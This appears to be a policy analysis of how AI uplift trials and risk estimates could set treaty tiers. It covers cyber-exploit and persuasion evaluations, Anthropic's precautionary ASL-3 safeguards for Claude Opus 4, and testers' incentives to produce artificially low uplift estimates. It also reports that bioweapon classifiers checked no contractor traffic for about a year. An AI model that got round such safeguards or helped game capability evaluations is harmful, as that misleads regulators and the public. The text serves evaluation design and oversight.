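Most risk models start from test scores, but a treaty based on uplift would need a model that starts from trial results. Halstead and Righetti (2026) provide one in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which covers malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. They imagine a trial in which AI lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers develop the most powerful kind of software exploit within three months, and ask how much yearly damage would follow.

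For each of five classes of attacker, they multiply the chance that the class could launch such a worm by the chance that someone in it would want to. If these products are p₁ to p₅, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

and the expected loss is that chance times the damage. Suppose only two classes matter, with chances of 20% and 10%, and an attack costs $10 billion. The chance of an attack is 28% and the expected loss is $2.8 billion. If AI doubles the first chance to 40%, the expected loss becomes $4.6 billion, so the marginal risk is $1.8 billion a year.

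Halstead and Righetti estimate the added loss at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, based on their own damage estimates and a survey of cyber experts and skilled forecasters. The calculation assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they disagreed strongly about how willing states would be to attack. Halstead and Righetti describe the evidence on willingness as fragmentary. Past worms give some guide, because individual hackers released many of them between 1998 and 2005, when doing so was easier, whereas biology has no such record of frequent attacks.

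### When the system does the task alone

The respondents expected AI to reach this level around 2030, which Halstead and Righetti now consider too late. They cite Anthropic's tests, in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of browser flaws twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and the institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. No defenders responded to the attack, so a real network would probably be harder to attack. Stronger models than Mythos Preview have appeared since.

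An uplift trial makes little sense for a system that can carry out an attack by itself. If a novice could never complete the attack, and the system completes it 30% of the time after one instruction, the risk ratio is infinite whoever gives the instruction. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a second measure, which divides the joint result of person and system by the result of whichever does better alone. Here it is 30% divided by 30%, or 1, so the person contributes nothing and a trial with more novices would only measure the system again.

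Someone without the skill could realistically hire a person who has it, so the system should be compared with a specialist on cost. The expected cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Suppose a specialist charges $4,000 for 20 hours and succeeds 80% of the time, while the system costs $300 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time. A success then costs $5,000 with the specialist and $1,000 with the system, a fivefold difference. But if the 30% comes from three successes in ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the specialist could cost from 1.1 to 11 times as much as the system per success.

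A criterion for this case could be: "A system belongs in this tier if, given one instruction and a stated computing budget, it completes the reference task for at most a tenth of what it would cost, at 2026 prices, to hire a qualified specialist to do it lawfully." These prices exist because companies already pay professionals to attack their networks with permission. Inspectors could repeat the test without recruiting anyone and run a hundred attempts instead of ten.

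Most specialists would refuse the work, so the lawful price probably understates what a criminal would pay. The test would then understate the system's advantage. As computing gets cheaper, a system could enter the tier without becoming more capable. This is reasonable, because more people could then afford to use it for attacks. The criterion should also cover how many attacks a fixed budget buys in a month, because the number of specialists is limited, while a system can run as many copies as its user can pay for.

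Work that no specialist can do has no price. Meta's framework suggests a substitute for price, since it refers to flaws that would take expert teams at least a month to find on average. A treaty could automatically place any system that completed work of that difficulty in the tier.

### Persuasion against professionals

Persuasion studies already compare AI systems with experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI persuader. The researchers compared the change in agreement with the change after a neutral chat about something else.

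| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. Before a second attempt, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, but it kept its lead. Such debaters are a far more demanding baseline than the search engine in a biological trial.

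The AI's persuasive lead over human debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at a human debater's speed and length. Its messages had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. Against coached debaters, the restricted AI's lead was 0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver. A treaty could limit the AI's writing speed without removing any knowledge from the model.

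In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers from a fundraising company raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people a new choice about donating and could not detect either effect.

Opinions also drifted back in the five to ten months after the conversations, reducing AI's effect from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The difference between them shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, while the ratio rose from 1.8 to almost 5. A listing body using the ratio would conclude that AI's advantage had grown, although little of the effect remained. The later ratio also means very little because the human effect was so close to zero.

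The participants were paid volunteers in text conversations with strangers. A larger difficulty is that changing someone's mind is not in itself a harm. The same skill can raise money for charity, and it becomes dangerous in fraud or covert political campaigns, where the outcome also depends on how many people the persuader reaches. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and that people were largely unable to tell them apart. A criterion could count false beliefs instead of changes of opinion, since false beliefs are closer to a measurable harm.

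### How much faster AI makes research

OpenAI's threshold for AI research equates a model with an extra engineer for every researcher, and one of Anthropic's concerns a doubled rate of progress. A speed-up on some tasks translates into a smaller one overall. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / [(1 − f) + f / s]

If coding takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it five times faster, research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.6 + 0.08), or about 1.5. Even infinitely fast coding would not double the speed of research unless coding took at least half the time. The formula is only a guide, because people can change how they work, for example by running more experiments when they take less time to code. Progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance doesn't directly supply.

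In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested that AI sped developers up instead. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers avoided submitting tasks that they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped less with the tasks they did submit, so the true speed-up was probably larger.

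A doubling in speed means 50% less time, which is outside both intervals. However, the trials cover software tasks with the tools of 2025, and AI research involves other work. They also show that a company can't establish a doubling by asking its staff. If the first trial's gap between perceived and actual speed applied elsewhere, people who felt three times as fast would be about twice as fast. The follow-up shows that a control group becomes harder to recruit as people come to depend on the tool. An inspector would have to rely on records of output, such as how much computing a company needs to train a model to a given score, and then separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed.

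### Whether one scale can hold them all

The ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend is hard to compare across these fields. In AI research, a ratio of 2 means twice the rate of progress, which would meet Anthropic's threshold. In persuasion, AI reached a ratio of almost 2 against human persuaders, but the effect had mostly faded within a year. In cyber attack, a ratio of 2 could describe the cost of one stage or the number of successful attacks, and the ratio may be infinite for a system working alone.

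Expected harm is a better candidate because it includes the number of attempts and their severity, which a ratio leaves out. It can also be used to compare cyber and biological capabilities. Parry and colleagues' forecasters thought the risk of a catastrophic outbreak in 2028 would be half a percentage point higher if a new trial showed large uplift. If the outbreak cost $1 trillion, that would add $5 billion of expected harm, within the $1 billion to $10 billion that Halstead and Righetti estimated for worms.

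That comparison is very rough. The outbreak figure is a minimum, because the damage could far exceed $1 trillion, and it includes no separate value for the lives lost. Both numbers come from small panels judging events with little or no precedent. If each is uncertain by a factor of ten, the scale can rank two capabilities only when their expected harms differ by much more than that. It might place mass-casualty weapons above online fraud, but it couldn't rank two capabilities whose order a treaty body seriously disagreed about.

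Persuasion and AI research don't fit on the scale yet. Nobody appears to have made a checkable estimate of the yearly harm from more persuasive AI. Faster AI research does harm by making other capabilities dangerous sooner, so a separate figure for it would count the same damage twice. A treaty could instead set how often to retest the other capabilities based on the measured speed-up in research.

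## Turning an uplift estimate into a treaty tier

A trial gives an estimate with an interval around it, but a treaty has to put each capability in one tier. Trials of the current size have wide intervals, which will often cross a tier line. The treaty then needs a rule for choosing the tier, and that rule can affect the result more than the estimate does.

### One estimate under two rules

Suppose a treaty sets thresholds at risk ratios of 1.5 and 3. A capability below 1.5 stays off the list, one between the thresholds enters a middle tier, and one at 3 or above enters the top tier. Hong and colleagues estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, for a typical task in the laboratory trial with novices.

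Under a *proof rule*, the listing body puts a capability in a tier only if the whole interval for its uplift lies above that tier's line. Under a *precaution rule*, it puts the capability in the tier unless the whole interval lies below the line.

| Rule | Figure that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1.42 | Off the list |
| Proof rule | Lower limit, 0.74 | Off the list |
| Precaution rule | Upper limit, 2.62 | Middle tier |

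None of these rules puts the capability in the top tier, because even the upper limit is below 3. A weaker rule requiring the body to show only that AI helps at all would also leave the capability off the list, because 0.74 is below 1.

The proof and precaution rules treat missing evidence in opposite ways. If the same estimate came from a quarter as many people, about 38, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 4.9. The capability would stay off the list under the proof rule but enter the top tier under the precaution rule. Under a proof rule, a developer that wants to avoid obligations therefore does best to run a small trial or none, but under a precaution rule it has a reason to pay for a large one. A precaution rule also needs a cheap way to dismiss harmless capabilities, because an untested capability has no upper limit on its estimated uplift and would start in the top tier.

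Larger trials can't settle every case. If the true ratio were 1.42 and a trial estimated it exactly, researchers would need roughly 20,000 people, about 130 times as many as took part in 2025, to bring the upper limit below 1.5. Even that may be too few, because some of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks, which adding participants can't reduce. When a capability is this close to a tier boundary, its tier effectively depends on where the burden of proof lies.

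The listing body also has to specify in advance which estimate counts. Hong and colleagues devised the analysis behind the 1.42 after the trial, and their registered main measure gave 0.79. The upper limit is 2.62 for both, so the tier is the same, but in another trial a developer could choose whichever analysis gave the lower tier.

### What each mistake costs

If the body fails to list a dangerous capability, attackers can use it until the next review, or indefinitely if the model's parameters are public. If it lists a harmless one, developers pay for safeguards that protect nobody and block some legitimate scientists. Too many needless listings would also weaken the treaty, because states would stop taking the tiers seriously.

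A body can weigh these costs directly if it has probabilities. Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which reproduces that figure closely, there is about a 41% probability that the true ratio exceeds 1.5 and about a 1% probability that it exceeds 3. Write P for the probability that a capability belongs in a tier, M for the cost of missing it and N for the cost of a needless listing. Listing is the cheaper choice when

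P × M > (1 − P) × N

At a probability of 41%, the body should choose the middle tier if a missed listing is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a needless one. At 1%, it should choose the top tier only if a missed listing is more than 100 times as bad.

The same formula shows what the proof and precaution rules assume. With a 95% interval, the proof rule requires P to be at least 97.5%, which makes sense only if a needless listing is 39 times as bad as a missed one (0.975 / 0.025). The precaution rule applies whenever P exceeds 2.5%, which assumes that a missed listing is 39 times as bad as a needless one. Neither assumption suits every capability. A missed listing might well be 39 times as bad if the harm is a pandemic, but probably not if it is a somewhat more convincing scam email. A treaty could therefore use the precaution rule for the most severe harms and the proof rule for the rest.

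### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had to make this kind of decision in May 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards but could not rule it out, so the company applied them as a precaution and reserved the right to remove them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the risk as a model helping a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon.

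Part of the evidence was the planning trial in which novices with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or below and significantly higher at 5 or above. Opus 4 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4, at 1.70, kept the ordinary safeguards.

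A precaution rule would have produced the same two decisions. The interval for Opus 4, on the assumptions used earlier for groups of nine people, runs from about 1.6 to 4.0 and so crosses 2.8. The interval for Sonnet 4, on the same assumptions, runs from about 1.1 to 2.7 and stays just below it. Anthropic did not describe its decision in terms of intervals, however, and it also considered other evidence, some of which conflicted:

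- In two long virology tasks that the models did alone, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling out the capability and scores above 80% as showing it. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, so this test did not rule it out either.
- On 33 questions about biological weapons, both models beat experts on 17, far below the cut-off of 27.
- Specialists from Deloitte found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, and that Sonnet 4 was clearly weaker.

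A strict precaution rule applied to each test separately would therefore have put Sonnet 4 under the stricter safeguards too. Anthropic instead weighed the tests together, which is reasonable for a company, but an inspector could not reproduce that judgment from the scores alone.

A treaty should not set a cut-off that its trial cannot reach, as happened with the cut-off of 5. The control group averaged 25%, so the ratio would have been only 4 even if everyone with the model had scored 100%. Anthropic's alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it meant a gap of 80 percentage points, since the largest possible gap was 75. The trial's results could be used to clear a model or could leave the question open, but they could never show the higher level of risk.

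The precaution had limited drawbacks. Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. It reported a moderate increase in computing costs and some false alarms, and created exemptions for vetted users. It also applied more than 100 security controls to protect the model's parameters.

It is still unclear whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards. In September 2026, according to the Florida radio station WDBO, Anthropic described Opus 4 as "well below the threshold" for helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. But the 2025 safeguards were mainly meant to keep the model from helping novices, so this doesn't show they were unnecessary.

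Putting a model in a stricter class also didn't guarantee that its safeguards were running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers checked no traffic on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A treaty would need inspectors to check the safeguards as well as the tier.

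### What a tier line has to specify

A tier threshold such as "1.5" is incomplete without a scale, a minimum success rate and a weight for severity. The following hypothetical capabilities show why.

| Capability | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Difference | Deaths per success | Added deaths per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4 | 0.3 points | 10 | 30 |
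| E | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 | 0.1 points | 1 million | 1 million |
| F | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 points | 100 | 20,000 |
| G | 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 30 points | 1 | 300 |

With tier thresholds at ratios of 1.5 and 3, only D reaches the top tier, although it adds the fewest deaths. Ranking by difference puts G first and E last, although E adds by far the most deaths.

The ratio also has a ceiling, because at most 100% of people can succeed with AI. If more than a third succeed without it, the ratio can't reach 3, and if more than two-thirds do, it can't reach 1.5. A treaty that used ratios would have to choose tasks that few people can do unaided.

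Using the difference changes the result of the worked case. If the line were a gain of 20 percentage points, the capability would stay out of the tier under both the proof rule and the precaution rule, because the interval for completing all three core tasks in the 2025 trial was −10 to 7 points. For cell culture alone, the interval was −2 to 28 points, so the capability would enter the tier under the precaution rule. The treaty therefore also has to specify whether the line applies to each step or to the whole sequence.

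With a minimum success rate, a capability would not reach a high tier just because success had risen from almost never to slightly more often. But a fixed minimum of 1% would exclude both D and E. The minimum should fall as the harm gets worse, for example by requiring at least one expected death per attempt. That rule would exclude D, which has 0.04 expected deaths per attempt with AI (0.4% × 10), and G, which has 0.9, but keep E, which has 2,000, and F, which has 40.

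Including severity brings the tier closer to risk, which Koessler and colleagues define as the combination of likelihood and severity. They cite industries that limit risk directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. For a UK nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These two nuclear limits are a factor of 100 apart, while the tier lines in the worked case are a factor of 2 apart and are based on much less data.

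Estimates of harm from AI are too rough for a continuous scale, so the body would probably have to use a few broad severity classes. Biological weapons would probably go in the highest. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives a virus's ability to spread far beyond its initial target as one reason for the company's focus on biology. The classes would be political judgments, but states can debate and record them, whereas using a ratio with no severity weight would implicitly treat all harms as equal.

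### How long a result stays useful

The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results 180 days later, on 18 February 2026. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, still cited the trial as evidence on uplift in the laboratory.

Models changed much faster. Anthropic alone announced at least six between November 2025 and September 2026, or about one every two months. Even a listing body that acted as soon as the results appeared would have relied on evidence from outdated models. If each release raised the ratio by 15%, as in the earlier example of drift, an estimate of 1.42 would pass 1.5 with the next release and 3 with the sixth, about a year later.

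A treaty could therefore give each result an expiry date, counted from the last day of the trial rather than from publication. Some events should trigger a retest earlier:

- a model scores higher on an agreed proxy test, by a stated margin, than the models in the last trial
- developers add a new way of helping users, such as live video or control of laboratory equipment
- someone publishes the parameters of a model at least as capable as those tested
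- investigators find that someone has used a model in a real attack or a serious attempt

The margin for the proxy test should be larger than the test's noise. Otherwise every release would trigger a trial, and nobody could run the trials fast enough.

METR also suggests running a continuous trial when evidence must stay current. Researchers would keep recruiting people and randomly assign them to a control group or one of the latest models, dropping older models as new ones arrive. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding a model is relatively cheap. They would also keep measuring the control group, which would reveal any rise in the baseline. But detecting a doubling from 6.6% takes about 317 people per group, so if a new model arrived every two months, they would have to recruit that many people for each one, plus a control group. A smaller continuous trial could detect only large jumps.

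Until a trial is complete, the listing body could place a model in an interim tier if proxy tests failed to rule out the capability. If the listing expired automatically, the developer would gain by delaying the trial, but if it never expired, the body would have no reason to hurry. The treaty could set deadlines for the developer to supply the model and for the body to finish the trial. If the trial ran late, the model could stay in the interim tier only if the developer had caused the delay. For the most severe harms, it could stay there whoever caused the delay.

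Proxy tests are becoming less useful for this purpose. A test can rule out a capability only if the model does badly on something easier than the real task. METR notes that companies could once rely on biology tests because AI systems scored below experts, but the systems now beat experts on most of them. Anthropic considered one virology test saturated in 2025 because even Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored above the experts' average of 22.1%. A saturated test can't distinguish one model from the next, so it can't trigger a retest. Researchers would need to keep writing harder tests and run each new one alongside the old one for a while to make their scores comparable.

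Because the link between proxy tests and practical ability is so uncertain, a proxy result should be able to move a capability up to an interim tier but not remove a capability that a trial has put there.

### Taking a capability out of a tier

Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task with tools from a fixed past year and 40% succeed with a new system. The ratio is 4, so the capability enters the top tier. Two years later, anyone can download a model with which 30% succeed. If the baseline included that model, the ratio would fall to 1.33 and the capability would drop off the list, even though the system is no less dangerous and people without it are now three times as likely to succeed.

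Losing control of the capability does not make it less dangerous, so a body should not remove it. Its ratio against the fixed baseline is still 4, so it should keep its tier. Only the obligations should change, as with foreign availability in export control. States might have to strengthen their defences, for example by screening DNA orders, instead of restricting one closed model.

Two other reasons for removal are better. A larger trial may show that the original estimate was too high. Anthropic reserved the right to lift its safeguards on Opus 4 after this kind of finding. Defences may also improve so much that attacks fail even with AI. This second reason concerns marginal risk rather than uplift, so a treaty that allowed removal for it would need separate evidence about defences.

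A removal rule also needs a standard of evidence. If the body removed a capability whenever a new trial's best estimate was below 1.5, a capability with a true ratio of 2 would leave the list in about 19% of trials as precise as the one in 2025. Requiring two independent trials to agree would cut this to between 3% and 4%. Requiring the whole interval to lie below 1.5 would cut it to about 0.2% in a single trial, but a harmless capability with a true ratio of 1 would then leave the list in only about a quarter of such trials. Trials with four times as many people would raise that to about 70%.

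The standards for listing and removing a capability have to be compatible. If listing required proof of uplift and a capability was removed whenever that proof was missing, a developer could get it taken off the list by running a smaller trial with a wider confidence interval.

### Who runs the test

Testers need a version of the model without safeguards, as in Anthropic's trials. A model that seems harmless only because it refuses may become dangerous once someone gets around the refusals. But Anthropic found that the finished models scored higher than versions without safeguards on one of the long virology tasks, so testers should try both and count the higher score.

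Uplift estimates also need to come from the right version of the model. The planning trial of Sonnet 4 used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model, so the result may have understated the uplift. Anthropic said it would do further testing.

Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds can create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A tester could get a low score without falsifying anything by giving participants too little time to learn the model, a clumsy interface, or only one model when real users could have several check each other's answers. People who had run uplift trials and were consulted for the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* said that participants often use AI less than researchers expect, and that training makes a large difference. A state that wanted to burden a rival's company could have the opposite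 incentive, and could make the model look more helpful by giving the control group poor resources.

Standard procedures would limit this. The treaty could fix the hours of training, the computing budget and the control group's resources, and allow any member state to challenge a result by running its own test. Both groups should get the training, as in the laboratory trial.

If only developers ran uplift trials, many models would have none. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven leading companies that had reported a trial as of July 2025. The count apparently covers only recent models, since OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial in January 2024.

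Secrecy makes outside checking harder. Anthropic does not publish some of its thresholds and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it shares the full assessment with outside testers. For nuclear risks, even Anthropic gets only high-level results from the US agency that runs the tests. STREAM proposes that developers omit hazardous details from the public report but give them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, which then confirms them publicly.

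METR has shown that an outside reviewer can disagree in public after seeing confidential material. Anthropic gave METR non-public information about the section of its February 2026 risk report on catastrophic risk from AI automating research in any field. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR published two versions of the review, one of the report as it first received it and one that accounted for expected changes, with an appendix on the differences.

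A treaty body faces a harder version of this problem, because details that let a state check a test of weapons uplift may also help that state build a weapon. The body could share the details only with a small group of inspectors, or it could test with harmless stand-in tasks, as in the laboratory trial, and publish everything. Stand-in tasks are easier to check but less like the real task.

STREAM provides a starting point for what a published report should contain. It has 28 criteria, covering:

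- the threat that a test relates to, and the scores that would rule a capability in or out
- how the testers built and graded the test
- the model version, its safeguards and the methods used to get the best performance from it
- the model's results, with their uncertainty
- the human or other baseline
- how the developer interpreted the results, including any notable disagreements and the time allowed before release

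Each criterion earns 1 point, half a point or none. To check that the scores didn't depend on the grader, five people graded two reports with a draft of the standard, and its developers then clarified the wording. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) has since applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025.

The score measures how well a company reported a test, not how good the test was. A badly designed test can earn full marks if the company describes its flaws. The first version covers question-based tests of models and is not sufficient for uplift trials. Its preliminary advice for trials is to report how researchers recruited participants, what training they gave, how they kept the control group from using AI, and how large an effect the trial could detect. A treaty would have to turn this advice into requirements.

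Replication by a laboratory in another state would be the strongest check. Other fields need replication too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when researchers test them with new data, and that about a quarter of articles in fields that require researchers to share data and code contain non-trivial coding errors. For replication to be possible, a developer would have to keep the tested version of the model available, along with the instructions and settings that the testers used.

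Even honest laboratories can disagree, because two estimates of the same capability can differ by a factor of about 2.4 through chance alone when trials are as precise as the one in 2025. One laboratory could report a ratio of 1.3, which is too low for the list, and another 3.1, which is in the top tier. The treaty should therefore require the body to combine the results instead of choosing between them. Combining these two would give an estimate of about 2.0, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.1. The best estimate would put the capability in the middle tier, but the precaution rule would put it narrowly in the top tier, and the strict proof rule would leave it off the list.

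### Three ways to use uplift

A treaty could use uplift as the main basis for tiers, as one factor among several, or only as a reason to exempt capabilities that people already have. The worked case has a different result under each approach.

| Role of uplift | What the estimate of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) would do |
|---|---|
| Main basis for tiers | Leave the capability off the list or put it in the middle tier, depending on the burden of proof |
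| One factor among several | Count as weak evidence of help, which the body would weigh with severity and other tests |
| Ground for exemption | Fail to earn an exemption, so the capability would stay in the tier that its severity put it in |

Uplift has a strong claim to be the main basis for the tiers because it measures what the system changes. Everyone would know which result puts a capability in which tier, and a developer could challenge a listing with a better trial. However, in a trial with 153 people, the upper limit of the uncertainty interval is about 3.5 times the lower limit, while the middle tier's upper line is only twice its lower one. Making the interval as narrow as the middle tier would take about 510 people, if the uncertainty shrinks with sample size in the usual way, and could cost over $6 million. That is affordable for a few capabilities, but the interval would still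 usually cross a line. Capabilities that no trial can test, such as those people might use in ways nobody has thought of, would have no tier.

Uplift could be one factor among several in setting a tier. Koessler and colleagues similarly think risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. METR sees trials as one source of evidence, although perhaps the most important. The body might set a starting tier by severity, then move the capability up or down one tier according to uplift, what the system can do alone and how easily defenders can respond. An error in one measure would then have less effect on the final tier. Anthropic reached its Opus 4 decision in roughly this way, by weighing a trial alongside other tests.

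The disadvantage is that two states could accept the same evidence and weight it differently, each in favour of its own companies. Fixed weights would prevent this, but there is little data to justify them. More factors also require more tests, which makes it even harder to keep up with new models. A treaty body could reduce that burden by starting with a simple filter. Anthropic (2026) proposes that US regulation cover large developers whose models take more than 10^25 computing operations to train, and perhaps add a threshold based on capabilities later.

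A treaty could treat a lack of uplift as a ground for exemption. A body would list capabilities by the harm they could cause, and a developer could then seek an exemption for anything that people can already do without AI. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes safeguards with a similar scope. They focus on help that is "additive to what is already possible without large language models" and do not aim to stop people from getting commonly available single facts. An assessor can often check such an exemption with a search engine, without a trial. Measurement errors also do less harm, because a failed or missing trial leaves the capability listed.

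The burden of proof is the same as under the precaution rule, but it falls on the developer. That suits severe and specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but not general skills. Programming contributes to cyber attacks, so a body that listed capabilities by possible harm might have to list it. Developers would then have to show, task by task, that their models add little to what programmers can already do. Developers of the better models would fail, because those models add a great deal, mostly for legitimate users. The exemption also needs a fixed baseline that excludes AI systems, to prevent drift.
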